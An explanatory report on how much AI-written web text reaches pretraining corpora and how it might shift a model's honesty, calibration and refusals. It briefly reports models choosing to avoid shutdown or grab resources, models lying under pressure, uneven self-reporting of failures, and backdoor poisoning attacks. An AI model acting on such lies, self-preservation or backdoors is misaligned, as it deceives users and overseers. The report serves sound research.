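# How Much AI-Generated Text Can Pretraining Absorb Before a Model's Honesty, Calibration or Refusals Change?

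## Pretraining, synthetic text and the behaviours at stake

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Language models have written a growing share of the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers who collect web pages today also collect synthetic text, meaning text written wholly or largely by a language model, and the next model learns from it.

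Suppose a developer trains two models that differ only in how much of their training corpus is synthetic, 2% for one and 10% for the other. The second finished assistant won't necessarily lie more often, refuse more requests or overstate its confidence more. The web was full of errors, spam, boilerplate and garbled text (baseline noise) before language models wrote any of it, and developers built useful assistants from it anyway. Presumably, then, some amount of synthetic text has no visible effect. The contamination share, written ε, is the fraction of training tokens that come from the unwanted source. The tolerance threshold is the smallest ε that changes a chosen behaviour by a stated amount.

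### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words as an example. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training reduces a penalty called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows in the training text. The loss is 0.82 (−ln 0.44) if that word is "all" and 2.53 (−ln 0.08) if it is "that". An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

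The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose "all" follows in 44% of cases, "the" in 33%, and so on. A model that reproduces those frequencies has an average loss of 1.21. A model that puts 0.85 on "all" and 0.05 on each of the others has a lower loss when "all" comes up but a much higher loss otherwise, so its average is 1.75. Training thus pushes the model towards the proportions of the corpus. If synthetic text that always continues with "all" supplies 2% of the phrase's occurrences, the best prediction for "all" rises to about 45%; if it supplies 10%, the best prediction rises to about 50%. In a case this simple, the effect is small and proportional to the synthetic share. Honesty and refusal involve more than a single token, though, and a raw predictor goes through several more steps before it becomes an assistant.

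Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This was followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a short late stage on selected data such as mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the models to handle long documents. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

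These stages produce a base model, which imitates text. Given a question, it continues as a web page containing that question might, with a correct answer, a wrong answer or more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

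The borders between training stages are partly a convention. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describe including records of AI agents at work, already in chat format, in midtraining. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities merged every stage into one and trained on almost 80 billion tokens of purely synthetic text. Without post-training, they had to use the corpus itself to teach the model when to refuse. They wrote 20% of their knowledge questions to be answered with a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer teaches a model always to answer. The same reasoning should apply to web text, where synthetic pages could change a model's behaviour without containing any falsehoods if they answer questions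 in a different way from human-written pages.

Synthetic web text enters mostly during pretraining, but users interact with the model after post-training. Because post-training directly targets honesty and refusals, a shift in the base model may fade before users see it, or it may survive. Experiments on the base model alone can detect such a shift, but they can't show whether it lasts through post-training.

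### Four things called contamination

The opening question concerns web pages that a developer collects for training without knowing that language models wrote them. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate in a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, that 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI authorship.

Developers also add synthetic data on purpose, and in far larger amounts. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them rephrased versions of high-quality web documents; the training mix came to 20 trillion tokens. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. These figures don't show that a step from 2% to 10% is trivial, because developers who make synthetic data choose the source documents,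 the generator and the filters, and can drop whatever hurts the results. Strong models built this way show that a model can train on a lot of chosen synthetic text and still get good benchmark scores, but they provide little evidence about how a smaller amount of unchosen text affects honesty.

Text about AI systems is different from text written by them, and people write plenty of it, including news, science fiction and safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% documents showing AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave each base model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or grabbing resources. On the questions that the added documents covered, a model trained without those documents chose the misaligned action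 45% of the time. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI chose it 51% of the time, and the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Language models wrote both sets of documents, so the content, rather than AI authorship, must explain why the two results moved in opposite directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of text about AI, but only indirect evidence about the effects of AI-written text on other subjects, such as recipes and product reviews.

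Finally, an attacker may plant text to change a model. The usual aim is a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), nearly the same number of malicious examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. ε is the wrong measure for such an attack, because the planted text's share shrinks as the corpus grows while the attack still works. The same may not be true of ordinary synthetic pages, which contain no trigger and which nobody designed to do harm.

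"Contamination" is also commonly used to mean benchmark leakage, in which a benchmark's test examples enter the training data, so that "a score reflects recall rather than capability" (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). Leakage is relevant here only because it can distort the scores researchers use to compare two models.

### Measuring honesty, calibration and refusal

Discussions of model honesty tend to conflate how often a model's answers are false with how often it asserts something it does not itself treat as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It asks a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and takes a consistent answer as the model's belief. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. If the model's statement contradicts its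 belief, that counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not. The main measure, P(Lie), is the share of examples with a lie, and it ranged from 27% to 63% for ten leading models of early 2025. Across models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The two rates evidently need not move together, and a corpus with more factual errors might well raise the rate of false answers without changing the rate of lies.

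A base model trained on an error-free corpus would still give some false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate must be at least roughly the fraction of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and errors in the corpus would add to that.

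Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) traces to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin m weighted by the number of answers n_m in it:

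ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

An ECE means little without its binning rule. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five more with 50% confidence and gets four right. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps are |0.6 − 0.9| and |0.8 − 0.5|, so the ECE is 0.3. If all ten answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 70% and seven answers are right, so the ECE is 0. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that where accuracy is high, a model that always reports high confidence gets a low ECE, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. ECE also ignores the direction of each gap. The model in the example overstates its confidence in one bin and understates it in the other, so measuring overstatement requires keeping the sign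 of each gap.

Base models are often well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason. If a model puts too much or too little total probability on the responses it rates above some threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration before it and worse calibration after. The argument concerns agreement with the corpus rather than with the world. If a tenth of the relevant text confidently repeats an error, the loss is lowest when the model expects that error a tenth of the time.

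Measuring refusal requires both the share of harmful requests that a model declines and the share of harmless requests that it declines. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses signal detection theory to calculate two measures from these shares, one for how well refusals separate the two kinds of request (d′) and another for how readily the model refuses overall. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones, and after a change in training declines 97 and 30. Its d′ has fallen from about 2.5 to 2.3, so it tells the two kinds apart slightly less well, and it refuses more of both. A test with only harmful requests would show an improvement. If synthetic web text is full of stock refusals, this is the sort of change to look for.

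### Why an average can stay still

Most studies of synthetic training data report aggregate capability, either as the average loss on fresh text or as the average score on a set of benchmarks. Both averages can stay almost the same when a rare behaviour changes. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to a reply to a harmful request, and that contamination raises the loss on those tokens by 1, which cuts the probability of the right token to about 37% of what it was. The average loss over all text rises by only 0.0001, too little to see on a training curve. The contamination share, ε, is also an average, so it can hide large local differences. A corpus that is 2% synthetic overall could be half synthetic in passages where a user questions an assistant, since people had little reason to write such passages before 2022. The synthetic share within one kind of passage, called the context share,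 may matter more for an assistant's behaviour than ε does.

Averages over safety tests can also hide changes in specific behaviours. *K2-Horizon* compares the largest new model with its predecessor on nearly 90 tests of chat safety, and both averaged 0.901. But the score for answering harmless requests rose from 0.637 to 0.800, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) fell from 0.967 to 0.918. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether synthetic data contributed to either change.

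Tice and colleagues changed little except the documents about AI. The models received identical post-training and were tested with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct. The model without added documents still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI. The average over seven capability benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.45. Two of the seven scores fell by 11 points, and one did not change.

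Behaviour can also shift when the corpus has not changed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), repeated runs of reinforcement learning reached similar capability but differed widely in how often the model reported its own failures. The reward did not cover such reports, so training did not push the runs toward the same rate of reporting. A developer who trained one model on 2% synthetic text and another on 10%, and found the second less candid, would still have to rule out such chance variation before blaming the synthetic text.

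## How much AI-written text reaches a training corpus

Whether 2% and 10% are realistic contamination shares depends on how much synthetic text is on the web and how much of it gets past developers' filters. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages that adds a new crawl about once a month. Several groups have run AI-text detectors on samples from Common Crawl or a similar archive. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, mainly because they counted different things.

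### Pages, sites and articles

The broadest sample is Pew's, for which Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They used a detector, Open Pangram, to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of all pages and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release reached that score.

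These two figures are compatible because much of any crawl is old. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones, it will flag 10% of the whole crawl when newer pages make up just over a quarter of it. This calculation is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only websites that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per host. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly none before ChatGPT. Because a five-page site counts as much as a site with a million pages, the figure is a better estimate of the share of new publishers using AI than of the share of new text written with it.

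The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had article markup and a publication date. It estimated that AI had mostly written 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. A high share is unsurprising, because articles and listicles are the pages that businesses publish to attract search traffic.

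*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites instead, using 15 pages from each. It found that machine-written prose dominated 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
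| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, one page each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | Sites with at least 15 pages of prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite | Dated articles and listicles | Since early 2025 | About 50% |

The first row is the most relevant to a developer who trains on whole crawls. Its figure is somewhat too high for strictly synthetic text, because a score of 0.2 also catches human writing edited with AI. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* pointed out that some paywalled sites, whose text people presumably wrote, block Common Crawl. The crawl may therefore contain a larger share of AI text than the web does, but the crawl's share is the relevant one for a model trained on it.

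Synthetic text is also unevenly spread across domains. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A single ε for the whole web averages over domains whose shares differ about tenfold. None of these studies measured the synthetic share of passages where a user questions an assistant.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims become more common as the share of AI text rises. They had a language model extract up to five factual claims per page and paid people to check them. Across months, the share of refuted claims did not rise with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). But fifty checkers looked at five articles each, which is at most 250 articles over 33 months, or about eight a month, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors.

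The same researchers did find that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Unlike typing errors and garbled text, both differences push a corpus in a consistent direction.

### How far to trust the detectors

Pages from before ChatGPT can be used to estimate a detector's false positive rate, because language models wrote almost none of them. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of such pages. That error matters much more where AI text is rare than in a crawl where the detector flags 10% of pages. On .edu pages it flagged an average of 0.5% in 2021 and 2022 and 1.0% in early 2026, so around half of the recent figure is probably false positives. The .edu and .gov figures for 2026 also rest on only about 21 flagged pages. He, Govindan and colleagues similarly point out that if 5%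 of sites are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about one flagged site in six is a mistake.

Detectors are better at estimating how much of a collection is AI-written than at classifying a single page. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but detectors that both call about 95% of pages human would agree on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, each must have labelled human more than a third of the pages that the other flagged. Their totals were still close because the disagreements largely cancelled out.

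The amount of AI text that detectors miss is harder to estimate, since models keep changing. He, Govindan and colleagues relied on Binoculars, an inexpensive open detector that worked well on sites they generated in 2025. In September 2026 they generated 67 new sites with the updated version of a commercial site builder, and their method detected none of them, nor any of the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. They therefore treat 20.9% as a lower bound. Pangram's commercial detector correctly labelled all 1,320 pages in a small test.

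Graphite reports that each of its three detectors misses less than 5% of AI-written text, but it tested them only on text from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The plateau it reports near 50% may be real, or it may partly reflect newer models whose text the detectors miss.

### From flagged pages to a contamination share

Corpora usually pool crawls from many years, which dilutes recent AI text. Pew's figures for .com pages allow a rough estimate of how much. The detector flagged the following shares in the eleven half-years from early 2021 to early 2026:

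1.09, 1.04, 1.08, 1.07, 1.63, 2.76, 3.76, 4.70, 5.48, 6.64 and 9.35%

The average across the eleven half-years is 3.5%. The first four came before ChatGPT and average 1.07%, which is an estimate of the false positive rate. Subtracting that rate leaves about 2.4% for a corpus that draws equally on all eleven.

This estimate assumes that the false positive rate stayed constant, that the detector missed nothing and that the developer applied no filter. It also depends heavily on which crawls are used. Counting every sampled .com page equally raises the estimate to 3.2%, because Pew's sample has more crawls from recent half-years. A corpus made only from early 2026 crawls would be 8.3% AI-written. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes using 110 crawls that go back to 2013. Adding the clean years from 2013 to 2020, with equal weight, lowers the estimate to about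 1%. So 2% is plausible for a pooled web corpus, but 10% would require mostly recent pages.

All of these are shares of pages, whereas ε is a share of tokens. If s is the share of pages that are synthetic, and synthetic pages are on average r times as long as the others, then

ε = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

With s = 2.4%, ε is 4.7% if synthetic pages are twice as long and 1.2% if they are half as long. We have little evidence about which is closer. He, Govindan and colleagues describe one site that appears to have switched from human to AI writing, where the median post shrank from 474 words to 373. If that ratio held across the web, ε would be 1.9%, but one site is too small a sample to generalise from.

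### The noise that was already there

Even without any synthetic text, a raw crawl is poor training material. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a widely used open corpus, reports large amounts of "unnatural" language such as boilerplate and gibberish. The amount can be estimated roughly using work by He, Govindan and colleagues, who drew human-written sites for comparison from a sample of 2.54 million pages in the October 2014 crawl.

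They first extracted the main text of each page, leaving out menus, footers and other boilerplate. After this step, 23% of pages had at least 200 tokens of English. They then applied the quality rules of Dolma, an open training corpus, which reject pages with heavy repetition, few alphabetic words or too few common English words. About a fifth of the remaining pages failed. About a sixth of those that passed then failed a duplication test, because they shared more than half of their text with other pages on the same site. Altogether, 34% of the pages with enough English text failed one of the two tests, compared with 35% in crawls from 2020 to 2026.

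By this measure, a pooled crawl contained roughly ten times as many low-quality pages as AI-written pages. The measure is crude, because a rejected page may contain good paragraphs and an accepted one may be full of errors. Another 2% of AI text could still be harmful, because a model may be little affected by a lot of gibberish and yet learn a consistent habit from a small amount of fluent text.

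Some synthetic text may replace older spam. He, Govindan and colleagues found 18 sites that shared an advertising account and had over 290,000 posts in total, with each site crediting its articles to a single fictitious author. Another 32 near-identical sites linked to customers of a network that sells links to boost search rankings. People ran ad-funded content farms and link schemes long before ChatGPT, and if AI text only replaced that older spam, a rise in ε would exaggerate the change in the corpus. But the volume also seems to have grown. Among established sites in Bing's search results, the median ratio of newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release to those before it was 2.3 for machine-dominated sites and 0.7 for the others.

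Machine translation is another old source of noise, and it accounts for much of the web in languages with few speakers online. Pew's English-only sample doesn't measure it, so the 2.4% figure can't be assumed to hold for those languages.

### What filters do to AI-written text

Developers filter crawls heavily before training. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes removing near-duplicates and documents made up of short lists or boilerplate such as "Home" and "Sign up", which left 15 trillion tokens. For a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, a classifier rated each page's educational value from 0 to 5, and keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92% of the tokens. Some noise remains after filtering. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that automated filters can mistake rare but useful documents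 for junk, so stricter filtering also removes useful knowledge, and that exhaustive cleaning is too expensive at this scale.

Rule-based filters let a lot of AI text through. Every page behind the 20.9% figure for machine-dominated sites had passed Dolma's rules, as expected, since the rules look for broken text and language models write fluent, well-punctuated prose. Deduplication probably also works less well on AI text. It can remove 999 copies of an article that a spammer posts a thousand times, but most versions may survive if a model writes the article afresh each time.

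Quality classifiers might favour AI-written text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Three quality classifiers gave the rewritten documents higher scores on average. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it scored the rewritten text higher in all 26 subject areas. At the usual threshold, between 5% and 7% of the documents that the classifiers would have rejected passed after rewriting.

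The way developers train such classifiers may partly explain this. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from a Llama 3 model's scores. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 documents by the same criteria, the human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a similar Llama model. However, the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is unlikely to be typical.

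The classifier used for the DCLM corpus has a more direct link to AI text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's examples of good text came from highly rated Reddit explanations and from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and replies. The classifier scores web pages by their resemblance to these examples, so a page that reads like a chatbot's answer should score highly.

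*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, shows how strong such a preference can be. The DCLM classifier placed every sample from two popular benchmarks among the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only that 5%, the share of those samples in the corpus rises about twentyfold. The authors tested benchmark questions rather than ordinary AI-written pages, but the arithmetic is the same for both. If a filter keeps a fraction a of synthetic text and b of other text, the share after filtering is

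ε′ = ε·a / (ε·a + (1 − ε)·b)

Suppose that FineWeb-Edu keeps 8% of ordinary text, and that synthetic text has the advantage Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured, so 6% of the synthetic text that would otherwise have failed also passes. Then a, the share of synthetic text kept, is about 13.5%, b, the share of ordinary text kept, is 8%, and a contamination share of 2.4% becomes 4.0%. This is a guess at the size of the effect. Their rewritten documents imitated Wikipedia, but AI-written marketing copy generally doesn't, and a classifier that scores educational value may well reject most of it. Running a detector on the same crawl before and after filtering would measure the effect directly.

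Filtering out AI text is possible in principle but expensive. He, Govindan and colleagues paid about $100 to check 1,320 pages with Pangram's commercial detector. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, so checking one month's pages at that price would cost over $200 million. Screening groups of documents is cheaper. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scored collections of text by their vocabulary, their rare phrases and how much results from several small models differed on them. The method ranked collections by how contaminated they were, but removing more than the contaminated share risked discarding good human text. Legal, clinical and program text needed its own calibration because it is naturally repetitive.

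### Synthetic text that developers add themselves

The heavy filtering also gives developers a reason to make synthetic text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. They partly made up the shortfall by having language models rephrase web pages, and their dataset contains about two trillion rephrased tokens. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training and release another 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.

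Developers can deliberately add far more synthetic text than a crawl picks up by accident. The synthetic tokens made for Arcee's Trinity model would be about 40% of its training mix if all of them were used, whereas AI text that arrives unnoticed in a pooled crawl makes up perhaps 1% to 4%. The deliberate share can also be high in midtraining. Five of the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic supply 18.7% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, which also contains other synthetic sources.

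Even open reports often make it hard to work out exactly how much training text is AI-written. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts filtered and synthetic web text in one category, which makes up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or 46% overall. The text of the report does not separate the two kinds, and it lists further synthetic datasets elsewhere. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for every source in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens, but its overview groups the data by subject and type, such as code, mathematics and English web, not by whether a person or a model wrote it.

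The effect of accidental contamination is hard to measure in a corpus that also contains deliberately added synthetic text. If ordinary web text is 46% of a corpus and 2.4% of it is AI-written, the accidental share of the whole corpus is only 1.1%, and any effect it has must be separated from that of a much larger amount of synthetic text that the developer chose. The two kinds also overlap. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA rephrased pages from crawls as recent as mid-2025, by which time AI had written some of the originals. The rephrased versions total 2.1 trillion tokens, all of them synthetic, but an unknown part repeats text that another model had already written.

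## What robust statistics says about a contaminated corpus

Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how much bad data an estimate can absorb. The standard model comes from Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). Most of a sample comes from a distribution P, the one of interest, and a fraction ε comes from some other distribution Q:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The contamination model fits a web corpus well. Q is the distribution of synthetic text, and ε is its share of the corpus. P is the distribution of everything else, including baseline noise as well as good human writing. A developer wants a language model that behaves as if trained on P, but can train only on the mixture P_ε.

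Robust statistics usually places no restrictions on the contaminating distribution Q, because the statistician doesn't know what went wrong with the data. Its results therefore describe the worst case. Synthetic web text is one particular Q, and nobody chose it to do damage, so its effect may be much smaller than the worst case.

### The mean and the median

Suppose ten measurements all equal 10, and someone mistypes one of them as 1,000. The mean rises from 10 to 109, and a bigger error would move it further, without limit, while the median stays at 10. The influence function, the maximum bias and the breakdown point describe how the mean and median differ in this way at various amounts of contamination.

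The influence function is for vanishingly small amounts. Let T(P) be the value of the estimate on the distribution P, and let Δ_x be a distribution that always produces the value x. Then

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)P + tΔ_x) − T(P)] / t

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes the influence function as the effect of an infinitesimal contamination at a point x. For the mean, the size of this effect is the distance from x to the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, the size is 1.25 whether x is 1 or 1,000, according to the formula Loh derives in *Short course on robust statistics* (2025).

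The maximum bias is the furthest that any Q can move the estimate at a fixed ε. For the mean it is infinite as soon as ε exceeds zero. For the median of a standard normal distribution, the worst Q puts all of its mass on one side, and the median moves to the point b that solves

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2

where Φ(b) is the fraction of the normal distribution below b. With 10% contamination, Φ(b) is 0.556 and b is 0.14, so even the worst contamination moves the median by only about 0.14 standard deviations.

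The breakdown point is the smallest contamination level at which the maximum bias becomes infinite, in the definition that *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) uses. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. Multiplying the influence function by ε gives a straight-line forecast of the median's bias, which stays close to the true maximum only while ε is small:

| Contamination share | Forecast from the influence function | Maximum bias of the median |
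|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.63 | Infinite |

According to a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues, reproduced in Loh's notes, such forecasts tend to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5% and 25% contamination. At 25%, the forecast is already more than a quarter too low.

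An estimator whose maximum bias is finite can still be biased. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that when the contamination lies on one side, the median does not converge to the true centre as the sample grows. Contamination that pushes equally in both directions would cancel out. The differences that Dolezal and colleagues found in AI-written pages are one-sided.

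Klooster and Nielsen also show that the Tukey estimator, which ignores points beyond a certain distance, can recover the true centre despite one-sided contamination. Their proof assumes that the bad points lie far outside the range of the good ones. Garbled text might meet a similar condition, but a fluent AI-written page looks much like the human-written pages around it.

### A breakdown point for rates

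An error rate or a refusal rate lies between 0 and 1, so contamination can't push it to infinity. By the classical definition, such a rate never breaks down, even if synthetic text replaces the whole corpus. One outlier can move a mean of unbounded values arbitrarily far, but one changed answer among n moves a rate by at most 1/n. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) similarly notes that when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, outliers move the average error by at most twice their share of the data.

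Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, grows without bound as the probability a model gives to the continuation that appears approaches zero. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2. Training therefore discourages a model from giving near-zero probability to a minority of its corpus. As a result, contamination changes the model's probabilities, but any rate computed from them is still bounded.

A useful breakdown point for a rate needs a finite threshold. Lecué and Lerasle count the outliers a dataset can contain before an estimator loses its statistical accuracy. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) defines a δ-breakdown point, where δ is a finite amount of damage, partly because some measures of damage cannot become infinite.

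The version closest to a tolerance threshold comes from Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*. For a dataset x of n observations, an estimate θ̂ and a shift η, they define

BP_η(θ̂, x) = (1/n) · min{m : changing at most m observations can move θ̂ by η or more}

As η goes to infinity, this becomes the classical breakdown point. For a fixed m, the largest shift that m changed observations can cause is the finite-sample maximum bias.

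The same definition applies to decisions. Ke and Avella Medina reanalysed a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The original data showed no significant effect. With one of their robust estimators, changing a single observation could produce a significant effect at the 5% level, but not at the 0.1% level. The dataset's tolerance for bad data therefore depends on which conclusion one wants to protect. A corpus likewise has a different threshold for each behaviour and size of shift.

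Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hedge. In the worst case, changing 50 answers moves the hedge rate by 5 percentage points, so the threshold breakdown point for that shift is 5%. For any rate, the breakdown point for a shift of η is η, if the rate has room to move that far. The tolerance threshold for synthetic text is normally higher because it depends only on the changes that synthetic text makes, while the breakdown point allows any change.

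Ke and Avella Medina study estimates of a sample's centre and spread, and tests based on them, rather than neural networks. Their definition also assumes that the same data always give the same estimate, whereas training runs on the same data differ by chance. Applying the definition to a language model would first require averaging over several runs.

### What cross-entropy training learns from a mixture

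Suppose a model has unlimited data and unlimited capacity, meaning that it can match any set of probabilities. In a context x, its average loss on the contaminated corpus splits into two parts:

average loss = H(P_ε(·|x)) + KL(P_ε(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

Here p is the model's distribution over what comes next. The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, which the model can't change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) proves this for a family of such divergences, and the result applies here because tokens are categorical data. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces P_ε, which means the ideal learner learns the mixture rather than P.

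The mixture's proportions differ between contexts. By Bayes' rule, the fraction of passages beginning with x that are synthetic is

ε_x = εQ(x) / ((1 − ε)P(x) + εQ(x))

where P(x) and Q(x) are how often x occurs in the other text and in synthetic text. This is the context share. Let r_P be the rate of some behaviour after x in the other text, and r_Q its rate in synthetic text. The ideal learner's rate is (1 − ε_x)r_P + ε_x r_Q, so contamination moves it by

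ε_x(r_Q − r_P)

A shift of η therefore requires a context share of η / |r_Q − r_P|, and this is the tolerance threshold in that context.

Suppose that 10% of human answers to some kind of question contain a hedge, compared with 60% of answers from language models. Shifting the hedging rate by 5 percentage points then requires a context share of 10% (0.05 / 0.5). If only 13% of the models' answers contained a hedge, even a fully synthetic context would shift the rate by just 3 points.

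Converting this into an overall contamination share requires k = Q(x)/P(x), how many times more common the context is in synthetic text than in other text. The table continues the example with the 10% and 60% rates.

| k | Context share if ε = 2% | Context share if ε = 10% | ε that raises hedging by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 17% | 53% | 1.1% |
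| 49 | 50% | 84% | 0.2% |

When k is 1, hedging rises by 1 point if 2% of the corpus is synthetic and by 5 points if 10% is. When k is 10, it rises by about 8 and 26 points. For the same behaviour and the same shift, the tolerance threshold ranges from 0.2% to 53% of the corpus, depending only on where the synthetic text is. Nobody has measured k for passages in which a user questions an assistant, and it is more uncertain than ε.

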